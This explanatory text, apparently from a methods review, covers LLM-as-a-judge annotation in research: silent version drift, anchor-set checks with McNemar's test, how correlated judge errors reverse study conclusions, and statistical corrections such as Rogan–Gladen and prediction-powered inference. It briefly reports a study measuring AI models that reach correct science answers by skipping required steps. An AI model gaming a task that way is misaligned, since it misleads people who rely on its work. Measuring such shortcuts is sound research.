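Several studies from 2026 report that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, though the cause is often uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one such study, which tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The model name was an alias, so OpenAI may have pointed it at a different model.

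*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) is better evidence of a change in serving. It used a Claude 4.6 model whose name Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. During the study, one component of the model's yes–no bias halved while a related one stayed unchanged, and the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. Its use of reasoning also changed. In June, it reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, but it did so in every run in the configuration that the researchers later used to recover the earlier behaviour. They recommend recording the dates of data collection as well as the model's name.

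The most extreme result comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which measured how strongly a judge's preferences influenced an AI agent that adapts to its feedback. With the GPT-4o snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as the judge, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper reports that the protocol and model name were the same, and calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But exact zeros in every run could also mean that the code had stopped reading the judge's replies correctly, perhaps because their format had changed slightly. It will be much harder to find out which explanation is right after OpenAI shuts down the snapshot in January 2027.

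*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports slower drift in chatbots that rated the same items day after day. A model's ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the ratings of presidential actions by Gemini and three Claude configurations had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. By comparison, the same models differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points on a single day. These chatbots could search the web, so some of the drift may reflect the news. The news would not affect a judge that sees only an abstract and a list of criteria.

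### Testing a new version on an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of items, preferably with human labels, that the team runs on every new version of the judge. If the inclusion rate rises in a review that adds new papers every month, either the literature or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains how anchors distinguish these causes. A change in the judge affects the verdicts on both the new papers and the anchor items, while a change in the literature affects only the verdicts on the new papers.

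Suppose that a review team has an anchor set of 200 abstracts, with a much larger share of relevant ones than in the full collection. A later update changes 30 of the verdicts:

| | New version includes | New version excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version included | 77 | 23 |
| Old version excluded | 7 | 93 |

The new version seems stricter, because 23 verdicts went from "include" to "exclude" and only 7 went the other way. McNemar's test shows whether such an imbalance could easily be chance. It ignores the 170 unchanged verdicts and treats the 30 changed ones as coin tosses, since a version that was no stricter or laxer overall would be equally likely to change a verdict in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 23 to 7 is

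$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{30}{k} \times \frac{1}{2^{30}} = 0.005$$

Chance alone would produce a result this uneven about once in 200 tests, so the team has good evidence that the judge became stricter.

The test can miss a large change that is evenly balanced. If 15 verdicts had become stricter and 15 laxer, *p* would be 1 even though the judge had changed its mind on 15% of the abstracts. The team should therefore also report the share of changed verdicts. *RADE* (2026) defines this share as

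$$D = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for item $x$. A value above zero isn't necessarily a fault, because the update may have corrected mistakes, but it tells the team which items to inspect.

Some verdicts would change even without an update, because of numerical noise or random sampling. The team should run the old version twice on the anchor set, while it is still available, to measure how often its verdicts change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that this rate was 2.8% for one version and 7.0% for another in the study by Chen and colleagues. At 7%, about 14 of the 200 verdicts would change without an update. Thirty changes are clearly more than that, since the 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 200 is 11% to 21%.

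A test without a significant result doesn't show that the judge stayed the same. If only ten verdicts change, at least nine must go in the same direction for *p* to fall below 0.05. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that tests every week at a threshold of 0.05 could expect up to two or three a year, so it should use a stricter threshold or a method designed for continuous monitoring, such as the one in *Who Drifted*.

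That method also mixes anchors with the ordinary items instead of running them all at the start. If the review team inserted one anchor after every 20 abstracts, it would get 50 checks over a run of 1,000 and could see roughly when a change happened. The team must not use the anchors when developing the prompt, or the judge will do better on them than on new abstracts. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set of items at each update, because a fixed set can stop resembling the material the system now receives.

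McNemar's test works for yes-or-no verdicts. With scores, the team should compare the whole distribution. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines a pipeline that scored proposals and selected the top 30%. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge, 59% of the selected set changed. If the new judge had picked proposals at random, about 70% would have changed. The selection probably changed so much because the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so most of the selection must have depended on how the pipeline broke ties. A comparison of average scores could have missed this. The paper proposes auditing each new version before use with about 200 judge calls on anchor items, to tell a shift in the average from a reversed ranking or a loss of distinctions between items.

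### Which version is right?

The McNemar result shows that the judge became stricter, but not whether it became more accurate. Two very different sets of human labels would fit the same 30 changes:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Newly excluded abstracts that are relevant | 3 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Newly included abstracts that are relevant | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Changed verdicts on which the new version is right | 25 | 5 |

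In case A, the update removed 20 false alarms and gained two relevant papers overall. In case B, it lost 18 relevant papers overall. The *p*-value is 0.005 in both cases, because the test uses only the judge's verdicts.

If the anchor set has no human labels yet, reviewers need to read only the 30 abstracts whose verdicts changed to see which version is more accurate on the set. The two versions agree on each of the other 170, so they are either both right or both wrong. At two abstracts a minute, the reading takes each reviewer 15 minutes. Reviewers should not know which version gave which verdict. These 30 labels don't show how many mistakes either version makes in total, so correcting the inclusion rate for the whole collection requires labels on a wider sample.

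Two versions with the same accuracy can still give a study different results. In the running example, a new version that missed 10 relevant papers and wrongly included 70 others would make the same number of errors as the original judge, 80, so its accuracy would also be 92%. But its inclusion rate would be 16% instead of 12%, and the review would keep 20 more relevant papers. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare how often two versions were correct, so the MiniMax releases they tested could have disagreed on many pairs without differing significantly in accuracy.

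A new model version can change which papers a review includes without changing sensitivity, specificity or kappa. For example, the old and new versions could each miss 30 relevant papers and wrongly include 50 others, but miss different papers. If one missed mostly small trials and the other mostly large ones, the review could arrive at a different estimate of how well the treatment works.

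## How do judge errors change a study's conclusions?

Judge errors can shrink a real difference between two groups, hide it or reverse it. The effect depends more on whether the judge errs equally often in both groups than on how many errors it makes.

### How a trend can change direction

Suppose that the review team wants to know whether relevant papers have become more common. It takes 500 older abstracts, of which 10% are relevant, and 500 newer ones, of which 15% are relevant, and gives them all to the judge in the running example. That judge finds 70% of relevant abstracts and has a false-positive rate of 5.56%, the share of irrelevant abstracts that it includes. Its inclusion rates are

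$$0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.0556 \times 0.90 = 12.0\%$$

$$0.70 \times 0.15 + 0.0556 \times 0.85 = 15.2\%$$

The judge's errors shrink the true gap of 5 points to 3.2. The difference would be statistically significant with correct labels (*p* = 0.02), but it is not with the judge's labels (*p* = 0.14). The team could make up for the lost statistical power by screening about 2.6 times as many abstracts, which costs little with a judge.

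Now suppose that many older abstracts don't mention whether a trial was randomised, and that the judge tends to include a paper when the abstract is unclear. Its false-positive rate rises to 12% for older abstracts and stays the same for newer ones. The judge then includes 17.8% of the older abstracts and 15.2% of the newer ones, so relevant papers seem to have become rarer.

| | Older | Newer | Gap | Accuracy | Kappa |
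|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 10.0% | 15.0% | +5.0 | 100% | 1 |
| Example judge, same error rates in both groups | 12.0% | 15.2% | +3.2 | 91% | 0.62 |
| Example judge, more false positives among older abstracts | 17.8% | 15.2% | −2.6 | 88% | 0.54 |
| Much weaker judge, same error rates in both groups | 24.0% | 26.0% | +2.0 | 78% | 0.28 |

The judge in the last row finds 60% of the relevant abstracts and includes 20% of the irrelevant ones. It makes almost twice as many errors as the judge in the row above, but it gets the direction of the trend right. A team that chose between the two by accuracy or kappa would pick the judge in the row above, which reverses the trend.

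If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the true shares in the older and newer groups, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the judge's false-positive rates, and $s$ its sensitivity in both groups, the reported gap is

$$(s - f_2)(x_2 - x_1) - (f_1 - f_2)(1 - x_1)$$

The first term is the true gap, shrunk by the judge's errors. The second term is zero when the false-positive rates are equal. When they differ, it can be large, because the difference applies to all the irrelevant abstracts, which make up 90% of the older group. In the example, the trend reverses once the false-positive rate for older abstracts passes 9.1%.

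A larger sample makes up for the shrinkage but not for the second term. With 5,000 abstracts in each group, the reversed trend would be statistically significant (*p* = 0.0005). This is a particular risk with LLM judges because they make very large samples affordable.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. When a study compares the rates of two groups of equal size, this bias can shift the gap between them by at most 10 points. It reaches that limit if all the errors fall in one group and go in the same direction, which could turn a true gap of +5 points into −5.

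### Testing 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change the result of a statistical test. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

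Baumann and colleagues then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half grouped texts by information that came with the data, such as the party or the author's sex, and the rest by whether the texts contained a certain keyword. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with human labels and one with each set of model labels, and checked whether each model-label regression produced the same result as the human-label one at the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05.

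| Labels from | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses for which they showed one. The overall risk is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of hypothesis. By this measure, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The smallest did so about half the time, which is little better than the 53% risk for labels assigned at random.

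GPT-4o's labels produced false positives in 26% of the tests where no real difference existed. If the judge had made errors equally often in both groups, only about 5% of these tests should have come out significant by chance, so its error rate must often have differed between the groups. The keyword hypotheses may have contributed, because a word such as "economy" can both define the group and influence the judge's label.

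Even when the model labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the size of the difference was usually wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and fewer than 3% were within 10% of the human figure.

Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task with 489 essays, some labels had an F1 of 93% but a 50% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion. Across tasks, this risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology.

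### Which results are most at risk?

Baumann and colleagues report that the strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion is how close a result is to the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a *p*-value just above 0.05, the model labels produced a significant result in close to 70% of cases. Some changes near the threshold are unavoidable, since changing only a few labels can move *p* from 0.051 to 0.049. But random errors shrink differences, so they should have produced fewer significant results than this.

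Closeness to the threshold plays a smaller role in the researchers' own regression. The regression explains only 15% of the variation in errors, so a researcher can't use its factors to predict reliably which results are wrong. Of that 15%, 57% comes from whether the original analysis found a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from closeness to the threshold and 8% from F1. The wording and detail of the prompt account for less than 1%, although a better prompt can also help by raising F1.

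A borderline *p*-value is a useful warning that a result may be wrong, because a team can see it without any human labels. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of wrong results peaked when the *p*-value calculated from the model's labels was near 0.05. The share remained substantial further from 0.05, so a very small *p*-value does not prove that a result is correct.

Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk either. However, Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so most tasks for which they could calculate Krippendorff's alpha had a value of exactly 1. With so little variation in agreement, the result is weak evidence about whether the risk is higher on tasks that people find hard. It does show that a model can lead to wrong conclusions on texts that people find clear.

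### Choosing a model or prompt to obtain a result

A researcher who wants a particular result can try different judges until one produces it. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses.

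These figures measure how often researchers could reach a wrong conclusion by trying different judges, not how many do. They are high partly because each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations. If 90 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would be significant 99% of the time. But a single researcher with a few hundred dollars can now run that many judges in an afternoon. A researcher could also keep hiring new human coders until one gave the desired result, but Baumann and colleagues point out that this would cost too much to be practical.

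An honest team can do the same thing by accident. Suppose the review team sees the falling trend in the example, finds it implausible, and rewrites the prompt until the trend rises. The new prompt may be better, but the team chose it for the result it gave. It would be safer to choose the prompt by comparing verdicts with human labels in each of the two groups before anyone calculates the trend.

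Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings in advance, and report the results from every registered combination. This makes it much harder to pick a convenient result, but it doesn't help if all the judges make the same mistake.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

The models in that experiment are now old; GPT-4o, which had the lowest risk, dates from 2024. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models, but it is much smaller. It reanalysed three datasets with ten combinations of model and prompt, and GPT-5.5 was among the models.

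The first dataset was used to test whether Republican legislators in the US post more uncivil tweets than other legislators. They posted fewer according to the human labels, but more according to the labels from each of the ten combinations, and eight of those ten estimates were statistically significant. The worst combination, GPT-5.5-mini without examples in the prompt, mislabelled 48% of the tweets, and its errors were strongly related to party.

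If the human labels are right, a team that ran all ten to check its result would have found that they all agreed on the wrong sign. The models shared many of their mistakes. Among the five best combinations, both members of a pair mislabelled, on average, 52% of the tweets that at least one of them mislabelled. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%.

RoBERTa, a smaller, older kind of language model that the researchers had trained on human labels, gave almost the same estimate as the human coders. It had learned where these coders drew the line between civil and uncivil, while the prompted models probably relied more on their own standard of incivility.

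The newer models did better on the other two datasets. One analysis tested whether articles conveyed more of a political threat over time. GPT-5.5 with examples in the prompt closely matched the human result, while Llama and Mistral overstated the trend and GPT-5.5-mini with examples understated it. The other analysis tested whether incumbents run more negative campaign advertisements. The best models matched the human estimate, and others exaggerated it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera could tell which models were right only because they had human labels for every text.

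These three datasets show that a 2026 model can get one study's result almost exactly right and get the sign of another's wrong, but they are too few to show whether the overall risk has fallen since GPT-4o.

### Which jobs are exposed to AI?

Economists who study how AI affects employment often have a language model rate the extent to which AI could do the tasks in each occupation. They then use these exposure scores to test whether workers or places with higher scores have fared differently. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the same tasks and the most widely used rating instructions. The highest average exposure among the models was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

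A difference in averages alone would be fairly harmless. If one model's scores were all 3.6 times another's, the estimated effect per point would be 3.6 times smaller, but its sign and *p*-value would stay the same. The models must also have ranked the jobs' exposure differently, because the results changed in ways that rescaling can't explain.

Yin and colleagues used the scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time between more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate was negative and significant with one model's scores but positive and insignificant with another's.

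The county results conflict less than their opposite signs suggest, since the positive estimate is statistically insignificant and may be compatible with a small negative effect. But a paper based on the first model would have reported that AI exposure harmed counties, while one based on the second would have reported no clear effect. There is also no obvious correct answer to compare them with. Exposure depends on what AI can do, which changes from year to year, so two models' ratings may differ because of how they assess AI's abilities as well as how they assess the jobs.

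### Reanalysing political science

Political scientists have found similar changes in published work. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) revisits a study which found that Russian news was more likely to link the country's officials to good news than to bad news. Labels from some models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, reproduced this finding, but labels from two of the eight models gave an estimate with the opposite sign. One of those two, Gemma 3 27B, disagreed with gpt-oss-120b on half of the news fragments.

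Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu used 15 language models to relabel the data from 14 recent papers in leading political science journals. According to a summary by Eddie Yang (2025), the models' labels agreed poorly with the original ones and only moderately with each other. When the researchers repeated the original analyses with the new labels, the estimates varied widely and often changed the papers' conclusions. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt improved reliability only slightly.

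A changed conclusion doesn't prove that the language model was wrong, because some of the original labels in the 14 papers came from supervised classifiers, older programs trained on a sample of human labels, which also make mistakes. Yang reports that models agreed more with the original labels on tasks where they agreed more with each other. Disagreement between models can therefore help a team spot a difficult task, although the uncivil tweets show that agreement doesn't guarantee that the result is correct.

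### Human coders also make mistakes

Defenders of LLM judges reply that the human labels used as the standard in these comparisons can also be wrong. Human coders misread texts, and two teams with the same instructions can produce different data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets that found an average label error rate of at least 3.3%.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and independently labelled 100 texts per task. Thirteen language models, up to GPT-5.5, labelled the same texts with the same instructions. The three researchers' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaign messages to −0.02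 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

| Tasks | Alpha between people | Alpha between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The model ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest of the 13. The other 12 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they had trouble with the same texts as people did. On the first seven tasks, models matched a person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they didn't.

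Nakamura and colleagues had political scientists with relevant expertise label 20 texts from each of two studies. These specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models' labels had agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models' labels had differed.

Unclear instructions were part of the problem. When the researchers wrote clearer, longer rules for one task, agreement between people rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached 0.54 or more, but two small models did worse.

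These results support the claim that when a model and a person disagree, the model is not necessarily wrong. They are weaker evidence that models are as good as a careful human team. The three coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, which coding teams normally do. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

The results also don't show that human and model labels lead to equally reliable conclusions. A judge with the higher kappa can still reverse a trend, as in the example of older and newer abstracts. To compare the two kinds of labels, researchers would have to check whether the errors in each are related to the groups in the study.

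The most direct way to test how often a second human coding would overturn a published conclusion would be to have several human teams label the same data and run the analysis with each set of labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticise Barrie, Palmer and Spirling's 2024 comparison of several different models with a single pool of crowd workers, because a single pool would naturally vary less. Baranski and colleagues repeated one analysis with a second set of human labels, and the original finding held, but one result can't show how often conclusions would change. They may change regularly on tasks where people barely agree, but nobody has measured this on anything like the scale of Baumann and colleagues' experiment.

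Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts have more than one defensible label. Researchers calculate the result once with every ambiguous text counted as "no" and once with every one counted as "yes". For example, if 10% of the older abstracts and 13% of the newer ones are clearly relevant, and another 4% of each group are ambiguous, the share of relevant papers is 10% to 14% in the older group and 13% to 17% in the newer one. The change between them could range from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of seven, even if every clear abstract has the correct label.

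## Can a small set of human labels repair the results?

Human labels on a random sample can remove the bias that a judge's errors cause in a rate or a regression, so people don't have to label the whole collection. The labels don't show which of the judge's remaining verdicts are wrong, and a few hundred labels often leave the corrected result too uncertain to answer the study's question.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

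The oldest correction comes from medical testing. If doctors know how often a test detects sick people and how often it clears healthy ones, they can work back from the share of positive results to the share of people who are sick. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. With $p$ for the share of abstracts that the judge includes, $q_1$ for its sensitivity and $q_0$ for its specificity, the true share is

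$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.12 + 0.944 - 1}{0.70 + 0.944 - 1} = 0.10$$

The judge in the running example includes 12% of the abstracts, and the formula recovers the true share of relevant ones, 10%. But the judge's 120 inclusions still contain 50 irrelevant papers and leave out 30 relevant ones. The correction therefore helps a team report how common relevant papers are, but doesn't help it find them.

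The error rates must come from the same version of the judge that gave the verdicts. The newer version included 17.5% of the same abstracts. With the old version's error rates, the formula turns this into 18.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. With the new version's own sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.90, it gives 10% again. To measure these new rates, the team has to run the new version on the abstracts that people have already labelled, but it doesn't need new human labels.

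In practice, a team has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items that only the judge labelled, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant items that people labelled. Suppose the review team widens its search. Reviewers label 400 random abstracts, about 40 of them relevant, and the judge alone labels another 10,000. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is then 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. If the team had ignored the judge and reported the share of relevant abstracts among the 400,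 the standard error would have been only 0.015.

This correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is very accurate. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both when half of the items are positive, and about 93% when one in ten is, even with an unlimited number of verdicts. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

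### Adding the average difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average on the items without human labels, $\hat p_{\text{judged}}$, and adds the average difference between the human and the judge's labels on the $m$ items that have both. That difference is the human average on those items, $\bar y$, minus the judge's average on them, $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$:

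$$\hat\theta = \hat p_{\text{judged}} + (\bar y - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose the reviewers include 42 of the 400 abstracts and the judge includes 50. The average difference is −8/400, or −2 percentage points. The judge includes 12% of the other 10,000, so the estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%. The human labels alone would have given 10.5%. The method lowers this figure because the judge included 12.5% of the sample but only 12% of the rest, which suggests that the sample had slightly too many relevant abstracts.

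The standard error has one part for the judged items and one for the differences. The judge is wrong on 8% of abstracts and the differences average −0.02, so their variance is 0.08 − 0.02², or 0.0796:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0796}{400}} = 0.0145$$

This is barely better than 0.0150 from human labels alone. A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the judge less weight. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased:

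$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{judged}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The bracket compares the judge's inclusion rates on the two sets of items. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.53, which reduces the standard error to 0.0122. The last column of the table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

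| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.0209 | 206 |
| Human labels alone | 0.0150 | 400 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.0145 | 429 |
| Tuned version | 0.0122 | 606 |

The judge's uncorrected rate has a standard error of only 0.003, but the verdicts cluster tightly around the wrong answer, 12%.

The order in the table holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also proved that, for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version with the best weight is as precise as the data allow.

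### Why 92% agreement buys so little

Even with the tuned version, 10,000 verdicts add only as much precision as about 200 extra human labels, which one reviewer could produce in an hour and three quarters at two abstracts a minute. The gain is small because relevant abstracts are rare, and the judge makes nearly as many errors as there are of them. The variance of the differences is 0.0796, almost as large as the variance of the human labels, which is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09.

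If half of the abstracts were relevant and the judge still agreed with people on 92%, with equal numbers of errors in both directions, the variance of the human labels would be 0.25, but that of the differences only 0.08. With the original, untuned method, 400 human labels would give about the same precision as 1,100 without the judge.

Running the judge on more abstracts hardly helps. The correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, $\rho$, is 0.59 in the running example. With unlimited verdicts, the 400 labels would be worth

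$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{400}{1 - 0.354} = 619$$

It is more useful to choose the abstracts for human labelling according to the judge's verdict. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 48 inclusions and 352 exclusions. If the reviewers instead labelled 108 random inclusions and 292 random exclusions, the standard error would fall to 0.011. The estimate then combines the share of inclusions that people confirm with the share of exclusions that they find relevant:

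$$0.12 \times 0.583 + 0.88 \times 0.034 = 0.10$$

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how often AI models reach correct answers to science problems by skipping required steps. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and confirmed shortcuts in 35.2% of them. That figure isn't an estimate for all the solutions, because the researchers deliberately oversampled those the judge had flagged. They therefore estimated the judge's errors separately for flagged and unflagged solutions, and this correction raised every rate.

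With very few human labels, even the tuned version can do worse than the human labels alone, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, 2025) showed that for normally distributed scores, the tuned version does better only if the correlation between judge and human scores is above $1/\sqrt{m-2}$, where $m$ is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.24 for 20. Reusing the labels also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend estimating the weight on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging.

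### Corrections for regressions

Many studies use labels in a regression, for instance to test whether relevant papers have become more common. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, found that model labels can substantially bias such analyses even when 80% to 90% of the labels are correct. Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value:

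$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human label from the judge's verdict and the study's other variables. The indicator $r_i$ is 1 if people labelled item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researchers selected it for labelling.

Suppose reviewers label a random 4% of the abstracts. The prediction for each abstract the judge includes is 0.58, because 70 of the judge's 120 inclusions are relevant. An included abstract that nobody labels keeps the value 0.58. If a reviewer finds it relevant, its value becomes 0.58 + 25 × 0.42, or about 11, and if irrelevant, about −14. These values are right on average, though they make no sense as labels for single abstracts. A relevant abstract has a 4% chance of the value 11 and a 96% chance of 0.58, which average to 1. The researchers then run their regression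 on the corrected values.

This works however biased the judge is, as long as the researchers know every selection probability and none is zero. The probabilities can differ, so reviewers can read more of the doubtful abstracts. Confidence-driven inference, a related method from Gligorić and colleagues, does this systematically. Researchers ask the judge how confident it is and train a small model to predict where the judge is wrong. They then select more of the likely errors for human labelling and adjust the analysis for the unequal probabilities. Like the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, the method also estimates how much weight to give the judge's labels.

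*Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) reports that with 25 human labels, the intervals from design-based supervised learning contained the true value more than 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks. However, an interval that contains the true value can still be too wide to be useful to a study.

Researchers can use existing software to make these corrections. Fang and colleagues list packages that include `ppi_py` for Python and `dsl` for R. They note that some packages correct only the outcome of a regression. A team that uses the judge's labels as a predictor, for example to test whether uncivil tweets get more replies, needs a package that can also correct predictors.

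### What the corrections assume

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. They also require the same judge version, prompt and parser for the labelled and unlabelled items. They differ in which items people have to label:

| Method | Items for human labelling | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Any set on which the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the full collection | Borrowing error rates from another group or another model's answers |
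| Prediction-powered inference | A simple random sample | Using a set with extra relevant items without weighting it |
| Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference | A random sample with known probabilities | Labelling only the doubtful items, so that the others have no chance of selection |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen, despite its larger variance, because it still works if positive items are more common in the anchor set than in the collection. Suppose half of the abstracts in the team's anchor set are relevant. People include 50% of the set and the judge includes 37.8%, so unweighted prediction-powered inference would add 12.2 points to the judge's 12% and give an estimate of 24%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 10%, provided the anchor abstracts are no easier or harder to judge than the rest.

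The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between groups. In the earlier example of a reversed trend, extra false positives among the older abstracts turned a rise of 5 percentage points into a fall of 2.6. If the team corrected both groups with the same average error rates, the apparent fall would grow to 4.2 points. The team has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for older and newer abstracts.

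A laboratory that compares two chatbots can get the wrong result if it labels only one chatbot's answers and uses the judge's error rates on those answers for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. In biology, Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Google's Gemma 3 12B. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a J of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. One biology comparison that used shared error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before sharing any labels, and treating every corrected estimate with caution if J is low.

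As with an anchor set, the correction should use labels that the team did not use to improve the prompt, or the correction will be too small.

### When human labels alone did better

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels on the hypotheses in their experiment. They chose which texts to label at random, by the model's stated confidence, or by its predicted errors. They then analysed the human labels alone, mixed them with model labels, or applied a correction. For the methods that used model labels, they also tried three ways of choosing the model.

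In Baumann and colleagues' tests where no real difference existed, mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time. With only 100 human labels and no model, the rate was about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, which uses a model, reached the intended rate of 5% with the same number of human labels. This result is an exception to their conclusion that 100 human labels alone protect better against false positives than any method that uses a model.

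False positives alone are a poor basis for choosing a method. Labels assigned at random rarely produced false positives in the same experiment, but they missed nearly all the real differences. The corrections had a milder version of this problem, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mixture.

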